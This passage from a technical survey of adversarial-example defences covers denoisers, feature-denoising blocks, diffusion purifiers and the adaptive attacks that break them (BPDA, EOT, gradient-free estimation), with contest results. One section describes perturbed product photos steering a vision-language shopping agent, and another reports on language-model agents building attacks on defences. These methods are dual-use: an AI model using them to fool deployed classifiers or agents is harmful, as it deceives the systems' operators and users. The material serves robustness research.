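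A defence can have high accuracy against each attack and still do badly on the all-or-nothing score, which counts an image only if the defence classifies it correctly under every attack. If each of ten attacks fools the defence on a different tenth of the images, its accuracy is 90% under each attack, but its all-or-nothing score is zero. This score is closer to ideal robust accuracy than an average over attacks is, and AutoAttack counts images in the same way.

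### The 2018 contest

The second contest, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), was part of the hacking event GeekPwn. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, describe the rule changes. The organisers fixed $\varepsilon$ at 32, twice the previous maximum, and told the teams in advance. Attackers had one second per image instead of five, on a faster processor. They could study the previous year's code, which the 2017 rules had required teams to publish, but they still could not inspect the new defences.

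Xie and colleagues won the defence track with 50.6% against 48 unknown attackers. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other entry scored below 10%. The winning entry was a single adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 with a feature-denoising block after each residual block. GeekPwn (2018) announced TSAIL as the runner-up but did not describe its method, so the 40.8% is not evidence for or against the guided denoiser.

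Sharma and colleagues came third with a defence that rounded each pixel value to one of four levels, added random noise and passed the image to five adversarially trained networks. In their own tests, it scored 44.2% against TSAIL's winning attack from 2017 and 42.0% against the untargeted attack they were about to submit.

The second figure depended on a trick that exploited their attack's tendency to make classifiers answer "jigsaw puzzle". Whenever that was the top answer, the defence gave its second choice instead. This alone raised accuracy from 23.8% to 42.0%. They acknowledged that this was possible only because they knew the attack perfectly. In the contest, where each image had to be classified correctly against all 48 attackers, the same defence scored below 10%.

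### Retesting the 2017 winner

Xie and colleagues then applied the all-or-nothing rule to TSAIL's 2017 entry, using the ImageNet validation images, an $\varepsilon$ of 32 and the five best attacks from 2017. The entry had averaged 95% in the contest, but it classified 0.04% of these images correctly under all five attacks. Without the two most damaging attacks, it classified 13.4% correctly under the remaining three.

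The contest had ranked those two attacks only fourth and fifth. Preferred Networks, a Japanese company, submitted the fourth-placed attack. Most teams used the gradient to perturb each image separately, but this team trained a network in advance to turn a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. The network learned to flatten fine texture and add patterns resembling a jigsaw puzzle. When another participant rescored the contest with a method similar to PageRank, this attack came first, which Preferred Networks took as a sign that it was especially effective against the best defences.

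TSAIL had trained its denoisers mainly on iterated gradient attacks, so these patterns were probably unfamiliar to them. Liao and colleagues themselves suggested adding attacks generated by trained networks to the training set. Sharma and colleagues' untargeted attack used such a network, trained for an $\varepsilon$ of 16, and doubled its perturbations to reach an $\varepsilon$ of 32. This attack fooled TSAIL's 2017 entry on all 1,000 practice images. At the same $\varepsilon$, TSAIL's own winning attack fooled the entry on 69.9% of images and FGSM fooled it on 18.6%.

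Doubling $\varepsilon$ to 32 probably explains part of the collapse, since that was outside the range TSAIL had trained the denoisers for. It cannot explain all of it, because one attack had already reduced the entry's accuracy to 11.8% in the contest, where $\varepsilon$ never exceeded 16.

Smoother perturbations also got past the denoiser. In their targeted attack, Sharma and colleagues blurred the gradient with a Gaussian filter before each of ten steps. Blurring raised the share of images that TSAIL's entry assigned to the attacker's chosen class from zero to 62.9%, although the attack did not compute gradients through the denoisers. It also raised the success rate on NASNet, an undefended network that the attack had not used, from 0.1% to 29.6%, so part of the gain came from better transfer in general.

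One team in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge chose smooth noise because it reasoned that the winning defences of 2017, which used denoisers and random transformations, acted like filters that remove fine detail. Attackers could exploit that property without knowing the exact defence.

### What survives the confounds

The 2017 ranking does not show how much the guided denoiser contributed to TSAIL's victory, because the entry also had four classifiers, two of them adversarially trained, while the runner-up had one. The single-network tests by Liao and colleagues are better evidence that the guided loss helps against attacks like those in its training set. The contest showed that the whole system could withstand most of the attacks that other teams devised without seeing it.

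The failure in the retest is easier to interpret because it involves one complete system and requires no comparison. The system failed despite its ensemble and adversarially trained classifiers, so its high average score against unseen attackers did not mean that few adversarial examples existed.

Comparing that 0.04% with the scores of Xie and colleagues is less fair. The untargeted attacks that came first, second and fourth in 2017 were all computed partly on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, which was also one of TSAIL's four classifiers. Xie and colleagues trained their networks later, so the 2017 attacks on them had to transfer from other networks.

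Comparing models within the retest gives a better estimate of what feature denoising added. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 without denoising blocks scored 43.1% against the same five attacks. It scored 46.4% with four blocks and 49.5% with a block after every residual block. Most of the resistance came from adversarial training, and the blocks added three to six points. The ten-point lead in the 2018 contest does not isolate the effect of feature denoising, because the two leading entries may have differed in much more than their filters.

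Adversarial training also did best when attackers had more access. In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, attackers could send each defence 1,000 queries per image and see the label it predicted. The defences classified small images into 200 classes, and each defence's score was the median Euclidean size of the smallest successful perturbation. All three top defences used adversarial training, and Brendel and colleagues describe no denoiser in any of them.

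In both the 2017 competition and the Adversarial Vision Challenge, none of the leading defences whose methods the organisers describe used a weight constraint, so these contests do not rank denoisers against weight constraints.

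## Results when the attacker knows about the denoiser

The contestants of 2017 and 2018 could not inspect the defences they attacked. An attacker who has the denoiser can include it in the gradient calculation, which removes nearly all of the protection in most published tests.

### Denoiser and classifier as one network

A neural denoiser $g$ followed by a classifier $f$ is just a longer neural network. The chain rule gives its gradient:

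$$\nabla_x J(f(g(x)),y) = G(x)^\top\,\nabla_u J(f(u),y)\Big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

The matrix $G(x)$ lists how much each denoised pixel changes with each input pixel. An oblivious attacker leaves out $G(x)$ and takes the classifier's gradient at the attacked image instead of the denoised one.

The linear example from the first section had 784 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. If the signs are random, a 3×3 mean filter cuts the shift that FGSM causes from 0.784 to about 0.09 when the attacker doesn't know about the filter. But with the filter in place, each pixel's effective weight is the average of nine neighbouring weights, and an attacker who knows this can follow the signs of the averages and cause a shift of about 0.21. The filter still helps here because averaging shrinks weights with random signs, but it would not help if the weights had the same sign across wide patches.

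Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD through the guided denoiser and its classifier together, without adapting the attack to the defence. At an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%, compared with about 75% in the oblivious tests at the same $\varepsilon$. When they targeted randomly chosen wrong labels, the attack produced the target label every time.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, obtained the same result with half the perturbation. They repeated the oblivious test at 2/255 and measured 75% accuracy on 1,000 random images, with almost none of the errors caused by the attack. PGD through the denoiser, with the same 2/255 limit, reduced accuracy to 0% within 100 steps.

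The denoiser was not particularly difficult to attack. An attacker can backpropagate along the same path that Liao and colleagues used to train it, then continue to the input pixels.

### Whether oblivious tests matter in practice

Athalye and Carlini write that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". Carlini had helped to define the oblivious attacker, who does not know about the defence, but only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent. Many earlier defences already withstood oblivious attacks. They argue that a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it.

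Liao and colleagues considered black-box attacks more important, because attackers seldom have a practical system's weights. Their black-box tests did not cover an attacker who lacks the weights but knows that the system uses a denoiser. Such an attacker could train a similar denoiser and compute perturbations through it, since the paper describes the design and training took only 30,000 clean images. Experiments from 2026, described below, suggest that this kind of attack can work against many purifiers.

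### Median filters inside the attack

A median filter has a usable gradient because it passes on small changes to the middle-ranked pixel in each window, though it ignores small changes to the others. *Adversarial Example Defenses* included the filter in the model under attack and searched for the smallest Euclidean change that caused an error. The search succeeded on every image that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The table gives the average size of the change, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

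| Images | No filter | 2×2 median | 3×3 median | 5×5 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 | not given | not given |

Only the 2×2 filter on MNIST made the attacker's task slightly harder. The 5×5 filter made it much easier, possibly because its wide window erases parts of the thin pen strokes that distinguish digits. In tests by Xu and colleagues where the attacker didn't know about the filter, the 2×2 filter had restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 88% against Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack.

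Rounding the colours, the other half of feature squeezing, resisted attack somewhat better. Rounding CIFAR-10 images to three bits per colour raised the average change an attacker needed to 0.945, more than four times the size needed without rounding. The researchers still judged such changes imperceptible. The full feature-squeezing detector, which combines rounding with the median filter, was not much stronger than rounding alone.

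### Working around missing, random and vanishing gradients

PGD uses gradients, but some defences contain steps that are hard to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design makes the gradient useless. They describe three causes and how an attacker can overcome each one.

The first cause is a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward direction and replaces it with a smooth approximation only when calculating the gradient. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Since a denoiser's output resembles its input, the simplest approximation is to treat $g$ as if it left the image unchanged:

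$$\nabla_x J(f(g(x)),y) \approx \nabla_u J(f(u),y)\Big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

This is the chain rule above with $G(x)$ replaced by the identity matrix. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Random defences produce a different gradient each time. The attacker averages over several random draws $t$ and follows

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[J(f(t(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x J(f(t(x)),y)\big],$$

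a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a network many times. The attacker can then avoid differentiating through the cleaning step by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged.

Uesato and colleagues used a method that needs no gradient at all. It adds a random pattern $v$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, scaled by a small number $c$, to the image and measures the loss, then subtracts the same pattern and measures again. Averaging over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

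$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+cv_i)-J(x-cv_i)}{2c}\,v_i .$$

The estimate takes a lot of computation. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier with a perturbation limit of 2/255, this attack reduced accuracy to 29% with 256 patterns per step and needed 8,192 to reduce it to zero. A gradient-free test that uses too little computation can therefore make even an undefended network look robust.

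The table compares their results with those from the weaker tests they repeated first. They removed any adversarial training from the cleaning defences to isolate the effect of the cleaning step. PixelDefend moves pixels towards values that are more likely under a generative model, a network that has learned what typical images look like.

| Defence | Images and ε | Accuracy in weaker test | Accuracy in stronger test | Stronger attack |
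|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through the denoiser |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | PGD averaged over random draws |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | Gradient-free |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | Gradient-free |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% | Gradient-free |

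The iyswim team had used random resizing to finish second in the 2017 contest. Adversarial training was the only defence in the table that the gradient-free attack did not weaken further. The attack succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, which suggests that the network's gradients did not cause PGD to miss many adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. They reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% with perturbations of 8/255. Uesato and colleagues measured a close 10% with an unrelated attack, though on only 100 images, so the defence's weakness does not depend on one attack. The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

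### Signs that a test is misleading

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader doubt a robustness score:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM causes more errors than a many-step attack. The many-step attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack causes more errors than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Some images survive even with no limit on $\varepsilon$. An attacker free to change everything could replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should reach zero.
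- Trying 100,000 or more random perturbations finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising $\varepsilon$ substantially does not cause substantially more errors.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found several of these signs in one defence. They put Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses and restores images, in front of an ImageNet classifier. At 4/255, accuracy was 78.8% under white-box PGD but 48.8% under an attack that ignored the compression. Accuracy was still 77.8% after 400 steps of PGD at 16/255. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise made hardly any difference, so the gradient had given the attack no useful information. They then trained a small U-net to imitate Hyperprior and used its gradient instead, which reduced accuracy at 4/255 to 1%.

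A test can mislead even when none of these signs appear. The guided denoiser had a usable gradient, and the early tests overstated its robustness only because their attacks did not use it.

### Diffusion purification

Purification means cleaning an image with a generative model before classifying it. Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, describe the process in two stages. The purifier first adds Gaussian noise $z$ to the attacked image:

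$$x_{\sigma} = x' + \sigma z .$$

The purifier then removes the noise in a series of small steps. At each step, a denoising network estimates the clean image, and the purifier moves the image part of the way towards that estimate. The training loss is the squared pixel difference from the clean image, much like the pixel-loss denoiser's. But the training images contain only random noise, not attacks, so the purifier doesn't depend on having seen a particular attack.

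The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation. As the noise level $\sigma$ grows, noisy versions of clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart. But too much noise also erases the image's content, and the purifier may then produce a convincing image of the wrong class.

How well the noise hides a perturbation depends on how the attacker arranges it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. A change of 4/255 at one pixel is then about 16 times smaller than the typical noise there. But if all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image change by that amount, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 6.1. The noise along the perturbation's direction still has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the perturbation is about 24 times larger than the typical noise in that direction. Whether it remains after denoising depends on the denoising network.

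Diffusion purifiers are hard to attack because they are both random and very deep. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that AutoAttack fails against them because gradients vanish or explode, computing them takes too much memory, and the purification is highly random. The paper's own attack saves memory by backpropagating through the process one segment at a time. It also adds a loss on the intermediate images so that the gradient does not have to pass through every step.

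These defences are hard to test thoroughly because they take so long to run. According to Räber and colleagues, a purifier that Lee and Kim proposed in 2023 takes over an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card. At that rate, an attack with 400 steps and 20 random draws per step would take 80 hours for a single image, not counting the time to compute gradients.

### How the reported scores have changed

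DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) is the usual reference point. According to Räber and colleagues, Lee and Kim broke it with a better attack, then proposed their own purifier but tested it only against that same attack. The published ImageNet accuracies under ten-step PGD at 4/255 are 38.7% for DiffPure and 42.2% for Lee and Kim's purifier. Räber and colleagues ran a small test of Lee and Kim's purifier at 8/255 and measured about 20% accuracy.

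Attacks that do not limit $\varepsilon$ can do more damage. DiffBreak (2025) instead limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure, and it makes smooth, coarse changes that diffusion models tend to leave in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced both a version of DiffPure and a purifier that denoises in one step to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in three trials of 64 images each. The results show that these purifiers fail against coarse changes, as simpler filters do, but the test does not measure their accuracy at any particular $\varepsilon$.

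Nguyen and colleagues report the highest recent score on ImageNet, 44.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255, 2.1 points above the previous best. Their purifier adds more noise than earlier ones and repeatedly corrects the result to keep it close to the input, but not so close that the perturbation remains. It takes 29 steps and about one second per image, which makes it possible to compute the full gradient.

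They say that the defence does not rely on obfuscated gradients, but they conjecture that the extra noise helps by misleading white-box attacks, which have to estimate what the diffusion model will do. If so, some of the gain may come from making adversarial examples harder to find rather than from removing them. An attack that averages over many more random draws would help settle the question.

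### Why gradient approximation fails on diffusion models

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier, using 500 images from the 2017 contest and an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255. The attacker had the classifier but not the purifier, and used a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps in its place. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against each purifier.

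| Purifier | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with averaging | PGD through the small purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian filter with added noise | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 22.6% | 69.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
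| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

The last two attacks both run images through the small purifier and average over its randomness. When computing the gradient, BPDA treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged, while the last attack differentiates through it. Using the true gradient quadrupled the success rate against DiffPure.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing each purifier's output with its input. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG return nearly the same image, so the identity function approximates them well. A diffusion purifier redraws parts of even a clean image. This explanation does not fit every row, since BPDA did better against SSNI, a diffusion purifier, than against JPEG. The attacker also always approximated the same small purifier, so the rows do not test BPDA on each purifier separately.

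Direct tests by Räber and colleagues support the explanation. For JPEG at 4/255, the identity approximation reduced accuracy from 70.3% to 18.7%. For CRDR, a compression network that fills in realistic detail, the same approximation reduced accuracy only from 61.7% to 56.4%, while the true gradient reduced it to 35.9%.

Attacks that Wang and colleagues computed through the small diffusion purifier transferred to all eight targets without queries to the targets or access to their gradients. Attacks computed through a mean filter, by contrast, succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Keeping a purifier secret, as a black-box defence does, therefore gives little protection if an attacker can practise on a strong public one. The attacker in these tests did, however, have the exact classifier.

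### A compression defence that resisted attack

Räber and colleagues tried to break compression defences and found that some stayed partly robust. They argue that this is because those defences produce realistic images. Ordinary compression leaves blur and blocks, which move the image away from what the classifier has learned. A realistic compressor adds plausible texture, such as new leaves on a tree, which can hide the perturbation.

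CRDR can run with low or high realism, so the two settings can be compared within one model. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under white-box PGD at 4/255.

| Setting | Clean | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 9.4% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| High realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 23.3% | 20.8% | 19.2% |

High realism improved the score at every number of steps, and its better clean accuracy explains only part of the gap. But the ten-step score of 36.1% was nearly twice the 400-step score. The published diffusion scores of 38.7% and 42.2% also come from ten steps, so they may be too high by a similar margin.

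Räber and colleagues reject gradient masking as the explanation for the benefit of realism, because the loss was about equally uneven with high and low realism. But it was roughly six times more uneven in both settings than for the classifier alone, so some masking may inflate the results in both. Putting CRDR in front of 11 leading classifiers from RobustBench lowered accuracy every time. Compression gave weak classifiers some robustness but added nothing to networks that were already robust.

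### Attacks on an agent in a web shop

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers placed in front of an AI agent that reads web pages. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both pictures and text, to choose which of five product photos on a shop page matches a request. The attacker tries to make the agent choose a wrong product and may change that product's photo by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

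Both attackers knew the agent's model, but only the second knew the defence, and it ran 60 further steps through the defence on the same page. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 pages. DC-4 is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to regions identified as important from the model's internal values, and DC-4⁺ also adds more noise elsewhere.

| Defence | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
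|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion with one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4⁺ | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG and random noise lost most of their benefit, while the diffusion purifiers kept more of theirs. Lin and colleagues note that the purifiers' figures are upper bounds, because the attacker has to follow gradients through the denoiser and fresh noise at every step. The attack averaged over only two random draws per step. DC-4⁺ may have done best because more noise removes more of the perturbation, or because it makes a two-draw estimate of the gradient less accurate. The test used 60 pages, so the results are also imprecise, with a range of 45% to 70% for DC-4.

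An attacker who does not know the defence's exact setting can still gain something by designing for a range that includes it. In a separate test, the agent answered questions about text in photographs, with perturbations of at most 8/255 and JPEG at quality 20 as the defence. Its accuracy was 70.6% against perturbations designed to survive JPEG at qualities from 60 to 95. Adding one attack designed for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered it to 58.5%.

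### Whether AI agents can build adaptive attacks

Tailoring an attack to each defence takes an expert's time. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences and concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could automate attacks on defences. Each agent received a defence's paper and code and had to produce images that fooled the defence. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 textbook versions, which experts had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the textbook versions but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the textbook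 versions.

Difficult research code explains part of this gap. Most of the defences the researchers considered would not run even after a few hours of manual effort, often because they relied on outdated software. The agents also made poor use of existing knowledge. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, but giving an agent the paper describing the attack did not significantly improve its results.

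Even these early results contradict the strongest reading of the 2020 claim, since agents broke some real defences without a human designing the attack. The results no longer show what agents can do, because the models tested date from early 2025 or before and much more capable ones have replaced them. If a current agent scored well on the benchmark, adaptive tests would take much less work, and designers would have less reason to publish a denoiser tested only against attackers who don't know about it.

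## Feature denoising inside adversarially trained networks

The guided denoiser corrects an image before it reaches the classifier, and an attacker can defeat the pair by following the gradient through both. Xie and colleagues, who won the 2018 contest, instead put filters inside the classifier to smooth its feature maps. They train the whole network on attacks computed with the filters in place.

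The idea came from comparing feature maps of clean and attacked images. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised a photograph of a digital clock, but misclassified it as a space heater after a PGD attack with $\varepsilon = 16/255$. In a feature map from the middle of the network, the clean photograph produced high values mainly on the informative parts, while the attacked one also produced them across irrelevant regions. Xie and colleagues treat these extra values as noise, and their example maps look much cleaner after filtering.

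Xie and colleagues found it hard to compare the amount of noise in different networks, because adding a denoising block and retraining changes the scale of all the features. Their paper therefore has no layer-by-layer measurements like those Liao and colleagues made, and its evidence for the blocks is the networks' accuracy under attack.

### A filter, a 1×1 convolution and a skip connection

Let $x_i$ be the list of values, one per channel, at position $i$ of a layer's output. The denoising block computes

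$$z_i = x_i + W y_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is a filtered version of $x_i$. The matrix $W$ is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels in the same way at every position. The added $x_i$ is a skip connection, which carries the unfiltered values past the filter. Apart from the median, the filters are all weighted averages over a set of positions $\Omega(i)$:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j .$$

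| Filter | Positions in Ω(i) | Weight f | Divisor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local means, Gaussian | The whole map | $e^{\theta(x_i)^\top\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}$ | Sum of the weights |
| Non-local means, dot product | The whole map | $x_i^\top x_j$ | Number of positions |
| Bilateral | 3×3 window | Either of the two above | As above, within the window |
| Mean | 3×3 window | 1 | 9 |
| Median | 3×3 window | No weights: the middle of the nine values in each channel | None |

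In the Gaussian version, $\theta$ and $\phi$ are two further 1×1 convolutions that the network learns, and $d$ is the number of channels.

The mean filter weights all nine positions equally. A bilateral filter gives more weight to neighbours whose features resemble those at the centre, so it blurs edges less. Non-local means weights positions by similarity across the whole feature map, so it can average one patch of fur with similar fur elsewhere in the picture. Averaging over more positions removes more independent noise, but adversarial noise is not independent, and the attacker can also alter the features that determine the weights.

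Because of the skip connection, the block adds a cleaner copy of the features to $x_i$ and leaves the noise in $x_i$ in place. Suppose a channel has a clean value of 1 and an error of 0.3, and the filter preserves the value but reduces the error to 0.1. If $W$ multiplies the filtered copy by 1, the block outputs 2 with an error of 0.4, so the relative error falls from 30% to 20%. If $W$ multiplies it by 3, the output is 4 with an error of 0.6, and the relative error is 15%. The network learns $W$ in training, which adjusts how much the filtered copy counts.

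The absolute error grew in both cases, from 0.3 to 0.4 in one and to 0.6 in the other. A weight constraint limits this growth, whereas the denoising block can make a network more robust even when the error grows, by strengthening the signal faster. The dot-product filter has no finite Lipschitz constant, since doubling every feature multiplies its output by eight.

### The non-local filter as self-attention

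Self-attention is the operation that lets each position in a transformer collect information from all the others. To compare it with the Gaussian filter, stack the features into a matrix $X$ with one row per position, and let $Q$ and $K$ hold the outputs of $\theta$ and $\phi$ in the same way. The filter is then

$$Y = A X, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(QK^\top/\sqrt{d}\big),$$

where the softmax makes all the weights in each row of $A$ positive and scales them to add up to 1. Self-attention computes $AV$, where $V$ is a learned mixture of the channels of $X$. Xie and colleagues leave this mixture out of the filter, so that each output channel is an average of the same input channel, as one would expect of a denoiser.

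The 1×1 convolution puts it back. Averaging over positions and mixing channels can happen in either order, so

$$(AX)W^\top = A(XW^\top) .$$

The filter and the 1×1 convolution together therefore compute the same thing as a self-attention layer with $V = XW^\top$. Transformers also put a skip connection around each attention layer. The Gaussian denoising block is thus essentially a single self-attention layer inside a convolutional network. Vision transformers, which apply self-attention to images, contain a similar operation in every layer.

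### How much adversarial training contributed

Xie and colleagues added four blocks to ResNet-152, one at the end of each main stage. They trained the network only on images attacked with 30-step PGD, using an $\varepsilon$ of 16/255 and a step size of 1/255. Each attack targeted a wrong class chosen at random. It started from the clean image in 20% of the training batches and from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of it in the rest. The 30 steps made training take about 30 times as much computation as usual, and even the version without blocks took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

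The tests used the same kind of attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with up to 2,000 steps. The attacker had full access to the network and computed gradients through the filters, so these tests were much harder than the oblivious ones that the guided denoiser passed. However, the attacks were targeted, which made them easier to resist than untargeted ones.

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
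|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, earlier method | not given | 27.9% | not given |
| ResNet-101, adversarial training | not given | 49.7% | not given |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training and four Gaussian non-local blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The earlier method was adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training that also pushes the logits for a clean image and its attacked version closer together. Under a ten-step attack, the best network here was 27.8 points more accurate than that method. A plain ResNet-101 was already nearly 22 points more accurate, which Xie and colleagues attribute partly to their implementation of adversarial training, though the two systems also used different networks. Moving to the deeper ResNet-152 added 2.8 points, and the denoising blocks added 3.2, less than an eighth of the total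 gain.

The denoising blocks also raised clean accuracy by three points, almost as much as they raised accuracy under attack. Under a ten-step attack, the network with blocks kept 85% of its clean accuracy, compared with 84% for the network without them. Under a 2,000-step attack, they kept 65% and 63%. The blocks may therefore improve accuracy under attack mostly by making the adversarially trained network a better classifier in general, and only slightly by making it more resistant to perturbations.

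### Ablations of the block

Adding any block gives the network more weights, which could raise accuracy without any denoising. Xie and colleagues tested this with a "null" block that has the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection but no filter. It has as many weights as the mean, median and dot-product versions. They also tried adding four ordinary residual blocks, which turn ResNet-152 into ResNet-164. In white-box tests with up to 100 steps, every filter did better than both controls, which is good evidence that the filters themselves helped against that attack.

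The filters did not work without both the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection. Removing the 1×1 convolution from the Gaussian version lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 52.1% at ten steps, slightly worse than having no blocks, and from 45.5% to 36.8% at 100 steps. Without the 1×1 convolution, the network cannot adjust the balance between filtered and unfiltered features, and the Gaussian version also loses the channel mixing that makes the block equivalent to self-attention. Without the skip connection, the training loss did not fall, presumably because four filters in a row discarded too much of the signal.

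The results are different with transferred attacks. The next table adds the null block and the other filters to the all-or-nothing retest with the five best attacks from the 2017 contest. The retest uses an $\varepsilon$ of 32/255, twice the size used in training.

| Blocks added to the adversarially trained ResNet-152 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Four null blocks | 44.1% |
| Four with mean, median or bilateral filters | 43.6–44.4% |
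| Four with non-local means, dot product | 46.2% |
| Four with non-local means, Gaussian | 46.4% |

Here the local filters did no better than the null block. The non-local filters scored about two points higher than it, so filtering explained only part of their 3.3-point lead over the plain network. The Gaussian version's extra weights made almost no difference. Xie and colleagues reported repeat runs for a ResNet-152 with ordinary training, and its clean accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. They reported none for the adversarially trained networks, so it is hard to judge how much of a one-point difference is due to chance.

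The network that scored 49.5% in this retest has a denoising block after every residual block, which adds 50 blocks, but the published comparison includes no network with 50 null blocks. More denoising blocks did not clearly help against white-box attacks. The contest winner, a ResNeXt-101 with a block after every residual block, scored 56.0% at ten attack steps and 40.4% at 100, while the ResNet-152 with only four blocks scored 55.7% and 45.5%. The training settings also differed slightly, so the number of blocks may not explain the difference in scores.

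Xie and colleagues also trained networks with denoising blocks but without adversarial training, and report only their accuracy on clean images. With four denoising blocks, ResNet-152 stayed within 0.2 points of its usual 78.9%. The smaller ResNet-50 gained 0.7 points from non-local blocks. These results are no evidence that feature denoising protects a network from attack on its own. Vision transformers suggest that it doesn't, since researchers still rely on adversarial training to make them robust even though every layer contains self-attention.

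### Results under untargeted attacks

Later tests of the same design used untargeted attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) tested the two ResNet-152 networks that Xie and colleagues had published. They also trained their own versions of both for an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255. Their attack raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one, and they ran it on 1,000 images. The table shows their results beside the original ones.

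| Test | ε | Without blocks | With blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, targeted, 2,000 steps | 16/255 | 39.2% | 42.6% |
| Qin and colleagues, untargeted, published networks | 16/255 | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Qin and colleagues, untargeted, retrained networks | 4/255 | 39.7% | 38.9% |

At 16/255, both published networks misclassified more than nine in ten images. The network with blocks misclassified 12 fewer images out of 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance. At 4/255, the network with blocks misclassified eight more images than the one without. The retrained networks used a smoother activation function than ReLU, so they were not exact copies, but their results don't suggest that the blocks help at 4/255.

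Qin and colleagues suspect that 16/255 is too large a limit for ImageNet. In the attacked images, they saw parts of other objects laid over the original picture. Since the change is visible, a low score at this limit may be less alarming than it looks.

Adversarial training held up much better than the guided denoiser. Qin and colleagues ran attacks that aimed for a random wrong class at $\varepsilon = 4/255$. These produced the chosen label on 0.5% of images when the adversarially trained network had no denoising blocks and 0.4% when it had them. At the same $\varepsilon$, Athalye and Carlini's attack had produced the chosen label every time against the guided denoiser.

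A change in training achieved what the blocks had not. Qin and colleagues added a penalty on the quantity

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|J(x+\delta)-J(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_xJ(x)\big| ,$$

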